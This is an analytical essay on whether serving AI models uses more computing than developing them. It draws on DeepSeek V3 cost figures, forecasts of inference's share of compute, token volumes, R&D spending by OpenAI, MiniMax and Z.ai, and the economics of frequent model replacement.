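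Outsiders have come close to these speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that 96 H100s running the model produced 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip node, compared with DeepSeek's 14,800. The comparison somewhat favors the outside team, because its test used inputs of only 2,000 tokens and chips with faster links, but the result makes DeepSeek's figures credible. It also shows that other companies can run V3 on their own chips, and DeepSeek's figures omit that use.

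None of these dates shows when the model had earned back its cost. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have taken in $562,027 a day, and the money left after serving costs would have paid for the training run in about 12 days. The company said its real revenue was much lower because V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night.

### What the $5.576 million leaves out

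According to ThePrint, DeepSeek's claim to have spent less than $6 million on chips for training helped cause a stock-market sell-off. The figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek stated this in its technical report, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out, but many people took the figure as the price of creating the model.

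Zhao and colleagues report that, in those experiments, DeepSeek tested each new technique extensively on small models, then briefly at large scale, before including it in the final run. For instance, it ran trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters to find out whether training in 8-bit numbers would harm accuracy. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model, and the $5.6 million figure excludes that model's training. It also excludes staff and data, because it is a notional rent for chip time. heise online's *DeepSeek*, citing the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the figure is probably only a small part of the total cost.

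Outsiders don't know how small a share of V3's development compute went to the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. If DeepSeek's ratio were similar, serving at the February 2025 rate would have taken 640 days to match the compute used to develop V3, rather than the 64 days needed to match the final run alone. Counting all development as training, instead of only the final run, therefore changes the answer far more than the corrections for attention and utilisation do.

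### Rarely used models, popular models and teachers

The time inference takes to use as much computing as a model's final training run is inversely proportional to traffic, so it varies greatly between models. With ten times DeepSeek's traffic and the same efficiency, a model trained like V3 would reach that point in 10 days measured by tokens, or a little over 6 days measured by chip-hours.

At the other extreme, suppose the model processes 100 million tokens a day. Measured in tokens, inference would take about 1,200 years to match the training run. Measured in chip-hours, it would take about 20 years, because the model has to sit in memory whether or not anyone is using it. *Think Before You Grid-Search* considers a model of this size on two eight-chip nodes, and sixteen H800s running around the clock would use 384 chip-hours a day. The chips would be idle most of that time, but the developer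 would still pay for them. The developer would probably withdraw the model long before 20 years had passed, and training would remain by far its largest cost.

Some developers train a large model and never offer it to users, keeping it to write training text for smaller ones. Such a model never reaches break-even through serving, and its internal inference may also be small compared with its training. At DeepSeek's speed, writing a trillion tokens with a model like V3 would take about 150,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of the original run. The model would have to write 18.6 trillion tokens, more than its entire pretraining set, to use as much chip time as its training did.

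The smaller model may have many users, though, and its traffic can be set against both training runs. If the teacher is R times the size of the student, break-even comes at:

T = 3 × (student's training tokens) + 3 × R × (teacher's training tokens)

If a teacher model is ten times the student's size and each is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the student would have to process 495 trillion tokens in use to match the computing spent on training both models. Matching its own training alone would take 45 trillion. At DeepSeek's 434 billion tokens a day, that is more than three years instead of about three and a half months. The formula leaves out the computing used to generate the training text, which would lengthen this period. If several students shared one teacher, the period would be shorter.

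### One run against a continuing service

Within weeks or months, serving a popular model will have used more computing than its final training run. This is the strongest form of the argument that inference takes more computing than training. By DeepSeek's figures, a year of serving at its February 2025 rate would have used 5.7 times as many chip-hours as the run that produced V3.

That ratio depends on how long the service lasts, however, because it compares a single run with a continuing flow of requests. Comparing the number of chips in use for each job avoids this dependence. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and served V3 and R1 on an average of 1,814. If DeepSeek had kept the training cluster busy with new runs after finishing V3, training would have continued to use more chips than serving at that level of traffic.

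## The claim that inference takes most AI computing

Published figures for inference's share of AI computing range from 30% to 90%. Several measure spending or electricity rather than computing, and some of the best known come from companies that sell inference hardware.

### Sellers' figures from 2019 and 2020

The highest estimates of inference's share date from more than three years before ChatGPT. In March 2019, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the company's technology conference that inference "is the big market". AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019) reports the remark along with an estimate that inference accounts for 80 to 90% of the cost of machine learning at scale. Amazon was introducing a cloud service built on the T4, an Nvidia chip designed for inference.

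When Amazon (2019) began selling the service that September, it attributed a similar figure to customers, saying inference could account for "up to 90%" of the operational costs of machine learning. A year later, while Amazon was promoting Inferentia, its own inference chip, a spokesperson told AIwire (2020) that for every dollar spent on training, up to nine were spent on inference.

Neither company gave data to support these figures, but they may have been right for many of Amazon's customers. A business that used machine learning to label photos or transcribe speech could train a small model occasionally, but had to keep servers running day and night to use it. A company developing large language models is in a very different position.

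Later writers dropped the qualifications. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), a study of how to save energy in training, cites Nvidia and Amazon for the statement that inference accounts for "80% or more of AI computational demand."

 A share of costs had become a share of computation, and Amazon's "up to" had disappeared.

### What Google and Meta measured

Google published a measurement in 2022. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) recorded the energy that all of Google's TPUs and GPUs used during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, plus the energy that ordinary processors used for inference. Inference took three-fifths of this energy in each year and training took two-fifths, according to *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022).

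Serving's share was probably somewhat below three-fifths. The measurement covered research and testing as well as production, so some of the inference presumably happened during development. Patterson and colleagues also say their method probably overestimates the energy ordinary processors used for inference.

Meta's figure from the same year is higher. *Sustainable AI*, by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, gives a rough split of power capacity: 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Power capacity is the electricity supply that Meta set aside for each activity. It can differ from the electricity used, especially if servers that answer users need spare capacity for the busiest hours.

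Wu and colleagues also estimated the carbon emissions of six models from their energy use. Inference's share was lower, at 65% for a translation model and about half for five models that recommend or rank content. Together, the six models accounted for the vast majority of Meta's inference computing. For one of the recommendation models, they also counted the energy used to store and deliver data, which reduced inference's share to 40%.

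These measurements are out of date, since they predate ChatGPT and most of Meta's inference then had little in common with a chatbot's. But they show that a company could serve billions of people every day and still use a third or more of its AI energy to make models.

### The two-thirds figure for 2026

The most common recent figure is a November 2025 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte (2025) that inference would make up two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. By August 2026, Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) was presenting two-thirds as the current share.

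Deloitte cites one source for these shares, the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025). Its author, Rodrigo Liang, runs SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the makers of chips optimised for inference. Liang wrote that training had led inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023 and that there was "an emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025. The article cites no data for either statement. It predicts that inference would become dominant in 2026 but gives no number.

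Deloitte doesn't explain how it got from there to two-thirds. Continuing Liang's figures in a straight line would give 58%. Deloitte also doesn't make clear whether it counts post-training as training or inference, although it cites an estimate that post-training takes 30 times as much computing in total as training the original model. That choice could change the result completely.

Other forecasters disagree even about the current split. Briefly's *CES 2026* reports that a speaker at the CES technology show in January 2026 told reporters that training had historically taken 80% of spending and inference 20%, and that these shares would eventually reverse. A month later, Lenovo's chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, said that training currently took 70% of computing demand and inference 30%, according to gmt8press' *Lenovo's CEO Yang Yuanqing* (2026). Yang expected inference to reach at least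 80% but gave no date. Deloitte's share for inference in the same year is more than twice Yang's. Lenovo sells computers, so it also has a commercial interest in the forecast.

McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will grow 35% a year and exceed 40% of all data-centre demand in 2030. Total demand, including work unrelated to AI, is forecast to reach 219 gigawatts that year. At that growth rate, inference would have taken about 20 gigawatts in 2025, a little under half of the 44 gigawatts used by AI as a whole.

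CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, confirmed in 2026 that more than half of its fleet serves inference, according to Activant Capital. This evidence is more direct, but it covers only one company, and "more than half" is consistent with both Deloitte's figure and a nearly even split.

### Token volumes from 2021 to 2026

Companies are more willing to disclose how much text their models handle. Many of the figures are for an API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. The table converts all the figures to tokens per day.

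| Date | What the figure covers | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | OpenAI, text generated | 6 billion |
| February 2024 | OpenAI, text generated | about 133 billion |
| July 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini alone, text processed | over 200 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's API | 8.6 trillion |
| October 2025 | Google, all products | about 43 trillion |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's API | over 21.6 trillion |
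| October 2026 | Google's API | about 46 trillion |

The entries for March 2021 and July 2024 come from *Output per frontier AI model*, a list of companies' public statements. The February 2024 entry comes from a statement by Altman, which Epoch AI took as 100 billion tokens a day when it estimated a break-even time of 300 days. But Altman said 100 billion words, according to Griffin (2024), in *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says*. At the list's ratio of four tokens to three words, that is 133 billion tokens a day, which shortens the break-even time to 225 days.

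PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* gives both October 2025 figures and reports that OpenAI's API volume had grown 20-fold in two years, or about 4.5-fold a year. By early 2026, OpenAI reported 15 billion tokens a minute, two and a half times as many as in October. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's API reached nearly 32 billion a minute a few months later, up 40% in three months. At that pace, Google's volume would grow almost fourfold in a year.

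Token volume at Amazon's cloud business may have grown even faster. Activant Capital reports that the business served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire previous history. At a steady growth rate, that would require volume to more than double every quarter.

There is no reliable world total to compare these numbers with. Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, handles 5 to 10% of the world's tokens. It also reports that Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, handles about nine times as many. Fireworks alone would then handle 45 to 90% of the world's tokens, which can't be right given the volumes at Google and OpenAI.

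### Why tokens from different models don't add up

The computing needed per token varies widely between models. By the 2N rule, a token takes nearly four times as many operations in DeepSeek's V4-Pro as in its V4-Flash, and Llama 3.1 405B takes about 31 times as many as V4-Flash. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same page can have different token counts in different models.

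The mix of input and output also affects how much computing a token count represents. Suppose one company generates a trillion tokens with V4-Pro. Another also reports a trillion, but uses V4-Flash, and 90% of its tokens are input, of which 95% comes from the cache. The second company's chips process only the 145 billion tokens that aren't cached. Ignoring attention, the first company uses 26 times as much computing for the same reported volume.

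OpenAI's figures show how much it can matter whether a token count includes input. If its API handled 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 after growing 20-fold in two years, it handled about 430 billion a day in October 2023. Altman's figure for all the text OpenAI generated in February 2024, including ChatGPT's, was about 133 billion tokens a day, so more than two-thirds of the API's tokens must have been input.

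Prices give a rough idea of how much computing per token varies among one company's models. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Quartz (2026). Luna had cost $1 until OpenAI cut its price by 80%, citing efficiency gains. The number of tokens can therefore rise while the computing used stays flat or even falls.

### The argument premise by premise

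*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, sets out the usual reasoning: training is episodic, while inference takes far less computing per request but happens on an enormous scale. With the trends of the past two years added, the argument runs as follows:

1. More and more people use AI.
2. Each task takes more tokens.
3. Agents generate requests without waiting for a person to type.
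4. A developer trains each model only once.
5. Inference therefore comes to dominate.

The first premise is true, but the number of users can't keep growing at its past rate for long. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in early 2024, over 800 million in October 2025 and over 900 million in early 2026. Another tenfold increase would put the number above the world's population. New users also explain little of the recent growth in tokens, because OpenAI's API volume grew two and a half times while ChatGPT's audience grew by about an eighth.

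Good evidence supports the second premise. OpenAI reports that people send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Reasoning also lengthens the answers, and Deloitte cites an estimate that long reasoning can take more than 100 times as much computing as a simple reply.

Agents increase token volumes further. Altman said in Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) that the heaviest user inside OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month. That is about 3.3 billion a day, more than half of what OpenAI's models generated per day for all users in March 2021, though the newer figure may include input tokens.

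But budgets limit this growth. Altman called cost a "huge issue" for customers. Activant Capital reports that Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding by April 2026 and then capped each engineer at $1,500 a month per tool. Microsoft cancelled most of its internal licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, citing the cost of tokens. Activant Capital considers such cuts marginal so far.

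Agents also add to development compute. OpenAI says that agentic work through Codex, its coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens its own organisation uses each week. Teams such as finance use some of these tokens, but any that researchers use to build models count as development compute. The third premise therefore supports growth in inference but doesn't show that serving will outgrow development.

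The fourth premise is true of a single model's final training run, but a developer that keeps making new models has to keep training. Meta was already retraining its search models every hour in 2022.

Even if all four premises held, the conclusion would also require serving's use of computing to grow faster than development's. OpenAI's API volume grew 20-fold in the two years to October 2025. Over nearly the same period, its total computing capacity grew about 17-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If computing per token had stayed constant, the API's share of that capacity would have risen by less than a fifth, for example from 20% to about 24%. If computing per token fell by more than about 15%, the share shrank. Google measured a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its use of machine learning grew from 2019 to 2021, but the split between training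 and inference didn't change.

### The world and the frontier developers

Much of the confusion comes from treating all the world's AI chips as if they belonged to the companies that train the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 10 to 15%.

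Epoch AI's later median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and their share was 51%. The shorter delay seems more likely, since CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks.

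Smaller developers use some of the rest of the world's chips to train and run their own language models, and other companies use some to serve models that anyone can download. Chips also generate images and video, control robots and run the systems that recommend content on social media. Even at Google and Meta, a large part of the fleet is used outside the frontier divisions. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and outsiders estimated that recommendation systems used about half of Meta's in mid-2025.

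This makes it possible for inference to dominate worldwide without dominating at the frontier. If frontier developers have a share f of the world's computing, then:

World inference share = f × (inference share at the frontier) + (1 − f) × (inference share elsewhere)

Suppose the five developers have 38% of the world's AI computing and split it evenly between development and serving, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025. Deloitte's two-thirds figure would then be correct if everyone else devoted 77% of their computing to inference. Companies that only serve downloadable models probably devote a larger share, while smaller developers and recommendation systems may devote a much smaller one, so the true figure could be higher or lower than Deloitte's.

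Inference's share of the world's AI computing can also change without any company changing how it divides its chips. OpenAI quadrupled its computing in 2025 while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading developers kept growing that much faster than the world total, their share of the world's computing would double in two and a half years. If all five developers' share doubled to 76%, with the same splits as before, inference would fall from 67% of the world's AI computing to 56%, even as the number of tokens served kept rising.

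## Why the cost of training recurs

If a developer trained one model and then did nothing but serve it, inference would eventually take nearly all of its computing. The argument that this won't happen has three premises:

1. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, loses most of its commercial value within months, when a better one appears.
2. Creating a replacement takes far more computing than the replacement's final training run.
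3. The developer works on the replacement while it serves the current model.

If all three hold, training is a recurring expense like serving, and the fair comparison is between a year's development compute and a year's serving compute.

### How long a model stays on top

OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, so GPT-5 and its update, GPT-5.1, were the company's main models for just over four months. Google released Gemini 3 Pro even sooner, on 18 November, and *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) says that it had arguably surpassed GPT-5.

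The pace of new releases didn't slow in 2026. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI had released at least five successors to GPT-5 in 13 months, less than three months apart on average. Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 in August and had released Fable 5.1 by mid-September.

The newer models were also more capable. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before.

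An old model works as well as it ever did, and some customers keep using it. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o after GPT-5 came out. But customers who want the best model can switch to a competitor's, and those who stay with the old one will expect to pay less.

### What GPT-5 earned in four months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tried to find out whether GPT-5 earned back its development cost. Because the public figures cover OpenAI as a whole, the three researchers treated everything the company sold during GPT-5's four months as one bundle. They revised their estimates in March 2026, mainly because new information pointed to higher inference costs.

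| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference compute, including free users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | about $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration for running the models | $1.7 billion |
| R&D in the four months before launch | about $5 billion |

The gross margin was about 30%, with a 90% range of 25 to 45%. OpenAI roughly broke even after its other running costs but before paying Microsoft its share of the revenue.

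None of that pays for R&D, which includes researchers and data as well as computing. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D between the release of o3 and the release of GPT-5, and GPT-5's gross profit covered less than half of it. At about $500 million a month, the gross profit would have taken ten months to cover the full amount.

The $5 billion estimate may be a little high. It assumes that 35% of the year's R&D spending occurred in those months, but Sevilla and his co-authors use a growth rate of 2.3-fold a year, which implies about 29%, or $4.3 billion. That is still more than twice the gross profit.

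A bigger difficulty is deciding which R&D to charge to GPT-5. The estimate leaves out R&D on earlier reasoning models such as o1, which probably contributed to GPT-5, and includes work that may benefit GPT-6. Adding GPT-5.2 to the bundle raises R&D spending to more than $7 billion and gross profit by March 2026 to about $4 billion. The authors think the larger bundle might break even with three more months of sales, which would mean a lifetime of about ten months. They compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure" because a developer has to earn the money back before a better model arrives.

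### How much of development goes to final runs

The estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute covers only one company in one year. Denain and Wu were able to check the pattern in January 2026, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong and disclosed their R&D spending on computing. Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the cost of the final runs separately.

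A developer pays to develop a model some months before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore compared each company's spending over a year with the models it released in the year that began one quarter later. They ran their cost calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip prices and uncertain FLOP counts.

| Developer | Spending period | Development compute | Share spent on final runs |
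|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent more than nine on other development, Z.ai about seven and MiniMax more than three.

The error ranges are wide, especially for MiniMax. Its final runs include Hailuo 02, a video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs make up about 12% of the company's spending, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. But even adding $51 million to the cost of the other final runs raises their share to only about 48%. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing bought from other companies. If Z.ai also did research on its own machines, the share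 for final runs was less than 12.3%.

More recent evidence supports this. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said a leading developer typically uses 50% of its computing for research, 10% for training the models it releases and 40% for inference. Training the released models would then take a sixth of the computing used for research and training combined.

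Anthropic's own statements also suggest a small share. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, a run of that size would cost about $140 million. At 10% utilisation, which is closer to what reinforcement learning achieves, it would cost $560 million. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for R&D.

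Experiments have also been getting larger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing each took to develop. Among those that needed significant resources, the computing required doubled every year.

### Weeks of training, years of development

The run that produced DeepSeek's V3 took about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The GPU hours Meta reports for Llama 3.1 405B work out to 78 days on 16,384 H100s. Dylan Patel says that pretraining Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about two months and less than 200 megawatts, when the company had gigawatts. Two hundred megawatts for two months is under 2% of the energy two gigawatts provide in a year.

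A developer can't easily use all its chips for one training run. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so training across several sites is hard to coordinate. In reinforcement learning, extra chips can generate more rollouts, but more rollouts don't necessarily make the model better.

The rest of the fleet is available for research, which has no natural end. Researchers try new architectures, mixtures of data and ways of computing attention, mostly at small scale, and scale up the promising ones. While one model is in its final training run, other teams are testing ideas for the next. OpenAI was probably developing GPT-5.1 for much of the time it was selling GPT-5.

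OpenAI's spending in 2025 shows how R&D and inference overlap. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho put the company's R&D computing at $8.3 billion for the year. If that spending grew 2.3-fold over the year, about $3.5 billion of it fell within GPT-5's four months, when the company also spent about $4 billion on inference. Inference spending was slightly higher, but the gap was much smaller than a comparison with GPT-5's final training run alone would suggest.

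For a developer that replaces its models at regular intervals, a simple formula turns break-even times into a comparison with all development:

Serving ÷ development = (time in service ÷ break-even time) × final runs' share of development

Measured in chip-hours, DeepSeek's service took 64 days to use as much computing as V3's training run. Suppose another model reaches that point equally fast and stays in service for 126 days, as GPT-5 did, and that final runs take 9.6% of its developer's development compute. Serving it would take about twice as much computing as its final run, but only 19% as much as development. With ten times the traffic, serving would take 1.9 times as much as development. Even a model that is replaced after four months can therefore take more computing to serve than to develop, if enough people use it.

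### Why developers don't train one model for years

A developer could try to avoid repeated training runs by training a single model for much longer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is a poor strategy. A run that starts later can use better chips and methods, so it will overtake an earlier run that lasts beyond a certain length.

In their simplest case, a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T. It buys chips at time S and trains until the deadline. What a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year from a starting value H, so:

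FLOP per dollar = H × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

Starting a day earlier adds a day of training but means buying slightly worse chips. For a short run, the extra day is worth more. For a long one, it adds little in proportion, while the loss from worse chips applies to the whole run. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the point where the two effects balance:

Best length = 1 ÷ g

The price-performance of chips was doubling about every two and a half years, a growth rate (g) of 0.281, which gives a best length of 3.6 years for a training run. Developers also gain by waiting for better training methods, which added 0.541 to the rate and shortened the best length to 1.2 years. Budgets were growing even faster, and a developer that waits for a larger one has another reason to start late. With all three included, the best length is 6.5 months.

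Developers can also add new chips partway through a run, so they don't need the whole budget before starting. Changing the training method midway is harder. In an analysis added in May 2026, the best length for a training run is 10.2 months when all three kinds of growth and the option to add chips are included.

Epoch AI has since updated the rates, with methods now improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. At these rates, the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2. Suppose two developers have the same budget and deadline, but one starts training two years before the deadline and the other 8.6 months before. The later starter gets about 2.2 times as much out of its budget, although it trains for little more than a third as long.

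The rate of improvement in methods is the least certain input. Epoch AI reports, with great uncertainty, that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. A tenfold yearly improvement would cut the best length to under five months. A later run can gain quickly. For example, Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and performed strongly, though its final run took about an eleventh as many chip-hours as Llama's, on less capable chips.

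The argument is more convincing as an upper limit on how long a training run should last than as a description of what developers do. New chips come out every year or two, not continuously, and developers keep using their chips after a run ends. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues concede that anyone renting chips would do better to wait and then train briefly on many more of them. Reuse and renting both favour short runs, which may be why actual runs last only two or three months, far below the limit.

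Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If that trend continues, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Even then, a developer that trained without a break would finish a new model about every nine months.

### Each model as a business of its own

In a 2025 interview with the podcast Cheeky Pint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why a company in this position can lose more money every year and still be healthy. In his example, each model costs ten times as much to train as the last and earns twice its training cost the following year.

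| Year | Training the new model | Revenue from last year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | none | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $200 million | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |

If each model were a separate company, it would be profitable. The combined company loses money because it is always paying for a larger model than the one it is selling. Amodei called the example cartoonish, and it leaves out the cost of inference. When the interviewer suggested that real models paid back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make a specific claim.

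On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave a version that includes inference, in which "each model makes money, but the company loses money." In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion training the model's successor.

In this example, training and serving a model cost the same over its life, but in the year the model is on sale, the company spends ten times as much on training the next model as on serving the current one. If training costs grew fourfold each year instead, the ratio would be four to one. That rate is closer to the growth in Anthropic's total spending on computing that Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If training costs stopped growing, the ratio would be one to one, and the company would still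 have to train a new model every year.

The GPT-5 estimates seem to contradict Amodei because they include different costs. Amodei counts the cost of training each model. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho count four months of all OpenAI's R&D against GPT-5, including salaries and failed experiments. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, and GPT-5's earnings would easily have covered a similar sum. But a developer can't produce a model without the experiments, so the broader count is the better guide to whether the business is profitable.

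### Could a developer stop training?

Amodei says that a developer that stopped training new models to keep the profits from its current one would fall behind and lose its customers. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, thought that such a company would "make profit for two months" before its margins disappeared.

Two months may be too pessimistic. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho expect business contracts to hold customers for longer and think models can stay relevant longer than GPT-5 did. No leading developer has tried selling an old model without training new ones, so how fast customers would leave is a guess. A developer that tried might well make good profits for a year, but its business would shrink as customers left to pay for inference on a competitor's newer model.

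Companies could also cut back on training without stopping altogether. Amodei argues that the benefits of training grow only with the logarithm of the computing used. Raising training's share of a company's computing from 50% to 70% multiplies training computing by 1.4, which improves the model only slightly, and the money may be better spent on serving the model or hiring engineers. Amodei uses 50% as a rough figure for where the industry will settle and expects the true share to vary. On this reasoning, training's share could fall well below today's level without getting close to zero.

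A developer that slows down risks falling behind only if its competitors keep training new models. If they all slowed down together, each could keep its model in service for longer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind, made in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is sympathetic but warns that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). In that case, much of the computing saved on pretraining might move to another form of training.

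### Several releases from one base model

Developers may pretrain a new base model less often than their release dates suggest, because they can post-train the same base model several times and release each result under a new name.

Kaplan's figures, as oaoage reports them, fit this pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, yet scored only 137. Capabilities therefore rose a great deal with little or no improvement in pretraining, though similar losses don't prove that models share a base.

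Sharing a base model saves computing, and it means that the computing used to serve several models should be compared with a single pretraining run. But the saving is small relative to total development compute. If final runs take 10% of development compute and half of that is pretraining, skipping every second pretraining run saves 2.5% of the total. Denain and Wu's shares already account for reuse, because they count a base model's training only once even if the developer released several versions.

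A developer that keeps its base model may still spend more on each release, because improving the model can take more reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

Version numbers don't show which models share a base. GPT-5.2 has a later knowledge cutoff than GPT-5 and reportedly a new architecture, so OpenAI may well have pretrained it from scratch, even though its number suggests a minor update.

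### Followers who copy

A company behind the frontier can skip many of the experiments the leaders paid for. It can read their papers, hire people who know what worked, or learn from a rival model's behaviour. It can also distil a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers.

This advantage appears to be large. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Yet he thinks these Chinese developers' models are not that far behind, at least as far as the public can tell.

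Followers would therefore be expected to spend a larger share of their development compute on final runs. MiniMax, which collected millions of exchanges with Claude, fits this prediction, with 22.6% going to final runs. Z.ai's share was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of its development compute on something other than final runs, so it was still doing substantial research despite the copying.

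A follower also has to keep copying, because its model becomes outdated as fast as anyone's and each new frontier model gives it something else to catch up with. It spends less on development than a frontier developer does, and if it has many users, it may well spend more on serving than on development. A company that only serves models it has downloaded has no development cost.

Cheap copying shortens the time leaders have to profit from a model, which gives them a reason to bring out the next one sooner. But if followers take too much of the revenue, the leaders won't be able to pay for the research. They can protect themselves by keeping their best models private for a while, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. Dylan Patel thinks a leader's internal models might stay six months ahead of what it sells, partly for safety and partly for this kind of advantage. But a model held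 back earns nothing from customers in the meantime, while the developer's older models face stronger competition.

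## Training more in order to run more cheaply

The calculation of break-even volume holds a model's size and training data fixed, but the developer chooses both. A developer can often spend more on training to get an equally good model that is cheaper to run, or spend less on training and have the model do more work on each request. A developer facing a very large inference bill therefore has a reason to train more, which brings the amounts spent on training and inference closer together.

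### Ways to exchange one for the other

Overtraining is the simplest way to reduce the computing needed for inference. The developer trains a smaller model on more text than would minimise training compute for the same performance, and the smaller model then needs fewer operations per token. Distilling a large model into a small one has the same effect. Developers can also prune a model by removing the parameters that matter least and retraining the rest.

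Developers can also do the opposite, using more computing for inference so that they need less for training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same problem many times and software keeps the best attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of including a correct one. Game-playing programs search through many possible continuations before each move.

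In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far each technique could go. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives the widest range over which each kind of computing could vary without changing performance:

| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
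| Search | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
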